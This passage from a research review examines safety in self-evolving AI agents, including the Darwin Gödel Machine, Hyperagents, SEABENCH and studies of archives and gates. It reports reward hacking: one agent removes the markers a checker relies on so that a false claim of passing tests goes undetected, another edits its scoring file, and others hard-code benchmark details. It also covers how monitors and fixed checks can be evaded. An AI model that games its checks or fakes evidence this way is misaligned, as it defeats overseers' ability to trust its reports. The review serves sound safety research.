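If the successful agent exploited a faulty test, however, the exploit could spread to agents that are not its descendants. Liu and colleagues ask the failing agent to look for general improvements, which may discourage this spread but cannot rule it out. Their family tree attaches each new agent to the line it modifies, so an investigator trying to find every copy of an exploit would also need to know which other agents' records influenced each change.

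### Hidden checks and protected evidence

Hiding the checking functions apparently made hacking less common, and it did not hinder the search. But it only withheld information, which Node 114 did not need to get past the checker, because the checker relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. The checker itself was unaltered and correctly reported that there were no markers.

A more secure design would have the sandbox record every command it runs and store the record where the agent cannot change it. A checker could then compare claims in the model's output with the record. If the output included a claim that six tests had passed but the record contained no test run, the checker would detect the false claim however the agent had changed its own code. The agent could still run a meaningless test to create a matching entry, so the checker would also need to examine what each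 command did.

Hiding the scoring code may also become less effective over time, because agents that repeatedly see their results can learn which changes raise the score. A record outside their control would remain useful even after they worked out how the checker used it.

### Hyperagents and what they can edit

In the original system, o1 proposed each change by following instructions that people had written for coding problems. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit on self-improvement. Getting better at coding also makes an agent better at rewriting itself, because that is a coding task too, but getting better at writing poetry does not.

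A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that performs the task and one that modifies the program. The second part can also modify itself, so the system can change how it looks for improvements. Its initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

The editable parts include the prompts, tools, memory, the agent's records, and the number and order of calls to the language model. The language model, task data, evaluator and number of rounds are fixed. The method for selecting parents is also fixed in all but one experiment. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the experiments comparable.

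*Hyperagents* tested its agents on two tasks in the same run. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score on held-out tests over five runs.

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
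| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions exaggerate the progress, because the initial agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Hyperagents did about as well as the version adapted by hand, with no statistically significant difference between them, and nobody had to rewrite the instructions for each task.

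The ability to find improvements also carried over to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues reused the program's modification component from earlier runs, keeping it fixed while it produced new graders. It raised the score by 0.62 within 50 rounds, while the original version of the component produced no gain.

Some hyperagents wrote code to monitor themselves. In one run, the agent predicted that 99 per cent of papers would be accepted and was right only 49 per cent of the time. Its monitoring code reported the imbalance, and a later version reached 63 per cent accuracy. Such monitoring can correct mistakes, but it is a poor safeguard because it is in the editable part of the program, where a later version could weaken or remove it.

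Fixed rules for the outer search may also control less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could run its own complete evolutionary search within a single round. It would choose the parents by its own rules, and only the final product would enter the archive. The researchers log every tool call, so the intermediate versions would leave traces, but they would not appear in the family tree. A time limit for each round restricts how far such a search can go.

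### Letting the newest agent choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made parent selection editable. The search began by choosing parents at random. In each round, the agent most recently added to the archive ran its own version of the selection code, and any agent could change that code when it modified itself. The table gives the median score, averaged over the same two tasks, in five runs of each method.

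| How the search chose parents | Test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| At random at first, then by the agents' own rules | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| By the researchers' rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a known method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. Later versions often increased the bonus when progress slowed. Zhang and colleagues think these rules did not beat the researchers' own rule because the agents made them too complicated and sensitive.

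The experiment measured performance, not whether editable selection is safe. Editable selection removes a protection of the original system, where an agent could give itself an advantage only through its score. The newest agent could now select only its own relatives or permanently ignore all the others. The next agent to enter the archive would take over selection, but the faulty rule might have chosen that agent's parent, and the agent might have inherited the same rule.

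The evaluator stayed fixed even here. An agent could influence which agents had children, but it could not simply give itself a higher score.

### The safety discussion in *Hyperagents*

Most of the safeguards, including sandboxes, resource limits, complete logs and human oversight, resemble those of the earlier system. The agents also had no access to the final test questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop agents from gaming the scores they receive during the search. They recommend varied and regularly updated evaluations, additional measures, held-out tests and human oversight.

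"Hyperagents" also warns that a system that learns from human decisions may amplify their biases. An agent trained to predict which papers conferences accept would learn any unfair preferences the reviewers have along with their good judgement, and as its score improved, it would reproduce those preferences more accurately.

Their broader concern is that self-improving systems may change faster than people can check them. They expect safeguards such as sandboxes and controlled evaluations to become harder to maintain as the systems become more capable. They think the main problem is weighing the benefits against the risks and deciding how much to trust a system, and that safety should not be defined only by absolute guarantees or full understanding.

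Zhang and colleagues write that safety will depend increasingly on how accurately the evaluation reflects what people want. But they also describe an editable evaluation process as a promising direction for future work, along with agents that eventually modify their execution environment and even their hardware. If an agent could edit its evaluation, a rising score would no longer be good evidence of improvement. People would need a separate evaluation that the agent could not edit, so the system would again have a fixed part.

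### A part that the system cannot modify

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues consider building written principles into a self-improving system from the start, but expect it to be hard to get the system to keep them. They briefly suggest one option, an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, but do not develop or test the idea.

In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, code outside the agents' control runs the tests, discards child agents that no longer work and stops runs that take too long. A designer could add a safety test at the same point, so that a child that failed it would never enter the archive, however well it could program.

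The agents would have to be technically unable to change the component. An instruction is not enough, since node 114 removed its markers despite being told not to. The component could run under a separate user account or on another machine, where the agents have no permission to alter files.

Even if the component were protected, it could fail if its information came from the agents. In the hallucination experiment, the checker remained intact but failed because an agent had changed the record it read. Similarly, an agent that could not edit a file of written principles might still delete the line of its own code that loads the file. The component would need to keep its own record of what the agents did and test their behaviour, as well as check that the file was still there.

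The component would also have to recognise unsafe behaviour, a problem every safety classifier faces. If its test is flawed and cannot be modified, the flaws will remain while the agents continue to change.

Halting the whole search whenever an agent fails the test can interrupt it unnecessarily, because the test may raise false alarms. If the test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe agents, a run with 150 safe agents has about a 78 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary stop. It would be less disruptive to quarantine the rejected agent and its descendants until someone had examined them, and to stop the whole search only for serious violations, such as an attempt to leave the sandbox.

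Keeping the search procedure or the set of tasks fixed may limit open-endedness. Hyperagents eventually stopped improving in these experiments, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be partly responsible. A protected safety test need not have the same effect, because designers could let the tasks and search procedure change while keeping only the test and its evidence out of the agents' reach.

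People would still need to be able to revise the test. Experts had checked SWE-bench Verified, a fixed evaluation, by hand, but only a later audit showed how many of its tests were faulty. A safety test could have similar errors. Coding agents might well help write the replacement, and if they do, someone other than the agents has to check it before it is used.

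## Safety tests on self-evolving agents in 2026

Since the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared, other researchers have tested whether agents stay safe when they change their own memory, tools or surrounding code. Such agents can become less safe through their own changes, which Shao and colleagues (2025) call "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) list the routes that earlier study examined: training that alters the language model, tools that an agent writes and immediately reuses, unsafe memories and instructions, and changes outside the agent.

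None of these routes needs an archive or a reward for novelty. The three 2026 experiments described below were not designed to reward novelty either, and only one studied archives like those used in open-ended search. They are therefore better evidence about self-modification than about open-ended search.

### Tracing a failure to a self-made change

Das and colleagues object that the misevolution study compared average safety before and after agents changed themselves. This comparison can't show whether a particular failure came from a self-made change or from chance, since the same agent may behave differently when it repeats a task.

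The benchmark gives an agent access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. The agent first does five ordinary tasks and may change itself in response to feedback. It then takes five safety tests, during which it can't make further changes. There are 48 such sequences. In each, the language model stays fixed and the agent can change only one part of itself: its standing instructions, the way it handles memory, or its tools and skills.

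The failures come from habits that are useful in one setting and harmful in another. For example, an assistant helping someone prepare for a medical appointment may have to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record. If it learns to always gather everything available, it may later reveal medical details to an employer. In one real case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive information only on request, when it should have been the default.

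To separate such failures from chance, Das and colleagues gave the same tests to a paired agent that could not change itself. They attributed a failure to self-evolution only if the paired agent stayed safe and a language-model judge gave the failure's link to an earlier self-made change at least 4 points out of 5.

By this standard, the evolving agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the paired agents failed none. The zero is a product of the method, in which a program rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the evolving agent failed and the paired agent passed. The failure rates across all 3,435 versions it tried are more informative: 32 per cent (1,105) for the evolving agents and 24 per cent (833) for the paired agents.

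The evolving agent alone failed on 514 versions, and the paired agent alone failed on 242. If self-made changes had no effect, these two numbers should be about equal. The 242 therefore give a rough estimate of how many such differences arise by chance, which suggests that nearly half of the 514 could be chance. Comparing the two agents is thus weak evidence about what caused any single failure. The results also depend heavily on the judge, Kimi K2.5, which was one of the three models under test. Das and colleagues note that a more exact test would compare two agents that differ in just one self-made change, but they leave this to later work.

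The changes also made the agents more useful. They completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks in the safety tests, while the paired agents completed 35.7 per cent. The risk depended on what an agent could change. The last column of the table is about a monitor that read the reasoning of agents based on Kimi K2.5 and tried to catch harmful outputs.

| What the agent could change | Tests with an attributed failure | Harmful outputs caught by the monitor |
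|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 37.1% | 88.9% |
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | 54.8% |

Overall, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on tools and skills because the fault can be in a tool's code while the reasoning of the agent using it looks harmless. For an agent that writes its own tools, someone would also have to inspect the code or its output.

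Each agent in this benchmark followed a single line of changes, without an archive of competing versions. Tracing a failure to its source would be harder in a branching archive. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that similar failures in several descendants do not prove that one agent passed the fault to another, because the failures may have a common cause. An investigator would need a record of each agent's origins and separate tests of the descendants.

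### Old scores that keep unsafe programs in use

After a test reveals a failure, the search still has to stop using the faulty program. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, studied why this may not happen. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check permission before acting, to make the programs use fewer resources. The first program in each series, called the founder, was correct. They recorded unauthorised actions independently of what each program reported, and required each program to complete all permitted work so that it could not pass by refusing everything.

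A program can save money by storing a permission and checking it again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This works until the service allows people to delegate permissions. If someone withdraws a permission they delegated, the token's version number stays the same, and the program keeps acting without permission. The program had passed every earlier test because delegation did not exist when the tests were written.

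Zhang and colleagues introduced new rules of this kind partway through 48 searches. Half used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. The other half used OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs and chooses parents partly for diversity. So these searches had archives and some pressure towards variety, but their goal was lower cost.

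In 22 of the 48 searches, an unsafe program kept the highest rank through the final edit, the 100th, because the archive still held its score from the old tests. Each of those archives also contained a correct program. In another branch of the same searches, the experimenters retested the archived programs after 20 edits, updated the scores and let the search continue to 60 edits. All 48 selected programs were then correct on the main tests. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, 3 were unsafe, compared with 25 when the search kept the old scores.

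Any gate at the entrance to an archive has this weakness, because it checks a candidate once, against the tests in use at the time, and the archive may keep the candidate indefinitely. Sheth and colleagues worry that an observer cannot vouch for a system's future outputs, but here even an unchanged program could no longer be considered safe after the rules around it changed.

### Checking parents and checking what runs

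An archive supplies both the parents of new programs and the program that people use. In a related experiment with 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues separately varied whether the choice of parents and the choice of program to use relied on old or current test results. The table counts unsafe programs in use at the end, and unsafe parents over the six generations after the change.

| Results used to choose parents | Results used to choose what runs | Unsafe programs in use | Unsafe parents |
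|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 of 72 | 47 of 432 |
| Current | Old | 22 of 72 | 0 of 432 |
| Old | Current | 0 of 72 | 46 of 432 |
| Current | Current | 0 of 72 | 0 of 432 |

Checking only the parents did not help, because the old program stayed in use whatever its successors were like. Checking only what ran was enough on these tests, even when some of the parents were unsafe. On new combinations of events, the version that checked only what ran had 2 unsafe programs in use, and the version with both checks had none. That difference is too small to mean much.

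The result is encouraging for searches that depend on stepping stones, because it suggests they can breed from an unsafe program without anyone using it. But the search still has to run the unsafe program's children to test them, which was harmless in this experiment because the programs ran in a restricted environment with simulated permissions.

### When every candidate fails

An up-to-date test doesn't remove the danger if the search has no rule for what to do when every program fails. Searches commonly keep the program already in use until a better one appears. If that program and all the proposed replacements fail the test, the search keeps running a program that has already been found faulty.

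Zhang and colleagues examined 432 recorded choices, each between the current program and two proposals. In 25 cases none of the three passed the full tests, and in 14 of these the rule kept an unsafe program in use. Returning to the founder would have been safe every time. All 14 came from three histories edited by Qwen3 Coder, the editor that most often failed to repair its own mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

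The founder is a safe fallback only while it still passes. In another experiment, a new rule made every earlier program incorrect, including the founder, so the search had to suspend the program's use during editing. Of 24 histories, 23 had a correct program after one round of edits, and the other had one after two. Such a pause is less drastic than stopping the whole search, but it also delays permitted work.

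### How agents recover

Recovery also depended on which program the language model edited next. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave the editors six rounds to repair them. The editors either revised the program currently in use or went back to the founder each time and tried again to make it cheaper. Both versions used the same tests and feedback.

| Editors | Still unsafe after editing the current program | Still unsafe after editing the founder |
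|---|---|---|
| The three models that had produced the failures | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The starting point mattered a lot for the first group but hardly at all for the other two models, which could repair most of the faulty code directly. An archive can preserve a search's faults, but it can also help the search recover by making it easy to return to an early ancestor.

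Safety tests moderately reduced the efficiency gains. Over 12 generations and 288 matched runs, ordinary editing for efficiency reduced running costs by 60.9 per cent, but only 193 of the final programs were fully correct. With full tests from the start, all 288 were correct and running costs fell by 43.4 per cent. Some of the cheaper programs saved money by skipping necessary checks, so part of the difference is not a real loss.

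These figures leave out the cost of testing. If each program handled only one batch of work before the next revision, testing cost more than the edits saved. At 100 batches per revision, the total cost with full testing was about 63 per cent of the founder's. Open-ended searches may be closer to the one-batch case, since they test many candidates that nobody uses.

A repaired search can also fail again, so a single test after a repair is not enough. One of the longer searches selected a correct program after 20 edits, an unsafe one after 63, a correct one after 68 and another unsafe one after 93. All four programs were different, so the archive had not brought back the old fault. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair the descendants of a faulty state, or on whether repairs last once an agent starts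 adapting again.

### Security as a second objective

Zhang and colleagues treated safety as something a program either has or lacks. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for degrees of security and compares this approach directly with a gate. Its candidates are harnesses, which consist of the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. Each harness fills in missing code in real software projects and receives two scores. Functionality is the percentage of tasks on which its code passes the project's tests, and security is the percentage on which its code withstands a known attack.

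With two scores there may be no single best harness. One harness dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The harnesses that no other harness dominates form the Pareto frontier. To cover different parts of it, the search uses several pairs of weights and keeps one harness for each pair. A harness's score under a given pair is

max[ w_f × (best_f − f), w_s × (best_s − s) ]

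where f and s are its functionality and security, best_f and best_s are the highest values that any harness has reached so far, and w_f and w_s are the weights. Lower scores are better. The formula counts only the larger of the two weighted shortfalls, so a harness can't make up for poor security with excellent functionality unless the weights favour functionality.

Suppose the best scores so far are 80 for functionality and 90 for security. Harness P scores 80 for functionality and 65 for security, and harness Q scores 70 and 80.

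| Weight on functionality | Weight on security | Score of P | Score of Q | Harness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 10 | Q |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 18.75 | 7.5 | Q |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5 | Q |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 7.5 | P |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | P |

If a change raised P's security score from 65 to 75, its overall score with equal weights would improve from 12.5 to 7.5. With a gate requiring a security score of 60, the change would make no difference, because P passes either way. But the second objective also keeps P as a parent in the last two rows. Security has no weight in the last row, so a harness that fails every security test could be the parent there.

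This search resembles MAP-Elites, except that its niches are preferences between two goals rather than kinds of behaviour. It has no growing archive of parents and no novelty reward. At the end, it selects the harness whose lower score is highest. In the example, it selects Q, whose lower score is 70, over P, whose lower score is 65.

### The measured comparison with a gate

Yu and colleagues compared several selection rules on 30 tasks, averaging three runs of each. The setups in the last three rows of the table used the same methods for editing and running harnesses and differed only in the selection rule. The last column gives the percentage of tasks on which the code was both functional and secure.

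| Selection rule | Functionality | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security as a gate | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum of the two | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Security as a second objective | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

With the gate, security ended only 3.3 points above where it started. Yu and colleagues explain that a gate treats all candidates above its threshold the same, so the search stops improving security once candidates pass. With a second objective, the search kept improving whichever score was further behind. This version produced secure code on about 28 of the 30 tasks, compared with 18 for the gate.

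A higher security threshold might have worked better. If the selected harness passed with a security score of 60, the threshold can't have been much higher than that, and the starting harness already scored 56.7. But a threshold of 90 would have rejected the starting harness and probably most of its early descendants. Minimal criteria novelty search has the same problem when no candidate meets the criteria. A threshold that rises as the population improves, like the one Gomes and colleagues used for robot swarms, would be a fairer comparison with the second objective.

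The second objective also depended on the rest of the system. The full version separates general improvements from those that suit only one benchmark and plans a new workflow for each task. Without these two features, the system's code was both functional and secure on 63.3 per cent of tasks, a lower share than the weighted sum achieved with them.

Security and functionality rarely conflicted in these tasks. In a separate run, the frontier held two harnesses in the early generations, but by the last generation a single harness scored best on both. The experiment therefore shows that a second objective can drive improvement when security and functionality go together. It is a weaker test of cases where more security means less functionality, which are the cases where the search would be most likely to keep insecure harnesses as parents.

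### Scores that did not carry over

The comparison with the gate used the same 30 tasks that guided the search, and Yu and colleagues show that such scores can be misleading. In one variant, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that did not lower functionality. The winning harness reached 100 per cent on both scores, but its code was not secure. The agents could not alter the grader in this run. When the researchers removed that protection in another test, the agent edited the scoring file and again got 100 per cent.

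For this reason, Yu and colleagues base their main claims on tasks that the search never used. On new tasks with familiar kinds of crash, the selected harness wrote code that was both functional and secure 86.7 per cent of the time, up from 50.0 per cent before evolution. With unfamiliar kinds of crash, the rate rose from 36.7 to 66.7 per cent. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't specifically show that a second objective works better than a gate.

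They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with the two scores combined into one. Its security score rose by 20 points on the search tasks, but on tasks with unfamiliar crashes it was no better than before evolution. Some of its agents had hard-coded details of the search tasks. One treated every fault as the same kind of memory error in the same part of a text decoder. The second-objective method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones.

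### Combining a gate with a second objective

A gate and a second objective suit different steps of a search. A gate sets a minimum level of security, which matters most when people are about to use a program and a failure would be serious. A second objective rewards security beyond that minimum but can't guarantee that every program meets it. Even a security score of 93.3 leaves about 2 insecure results in 30 tasks. A designer could therefore use security as an objective when choosing parents and a current pass-or-fail test when choosing what runs. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the pass-or-fail test can protect users even if some parents are unsafe. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods only as alternatives, not in combination.

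Gong and colleagues recommend making security checks part of candidate selection, as in older work on constrained optimisation, so that a search does not retain unsafe shortcuts. They do not test this recommendation. The poor result of the gate in *Harmony Harness* doesn't contradict it, because a check can keep out bad candidates without improving the good ones.

Adding a novelty reward to any of these systems would require a way to tell whether two agents behave differently. Yu and colleagues measured how much the code of 137 evolved harnesses differed. Among the 31 that had scores, the correlation between a pair's difference in code and its difference in functionality and security was only 0.03, so a novelty score based on code would mostly reward rewording. They suggest comparing behaviour instead, such as which tools an agent calls or which tasks it passes. But if the comparison uses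 the security tests that a harness passes, a harness that fails a new combination of them would count as novel, and the search would reward it unless a separate constraint prevented this.
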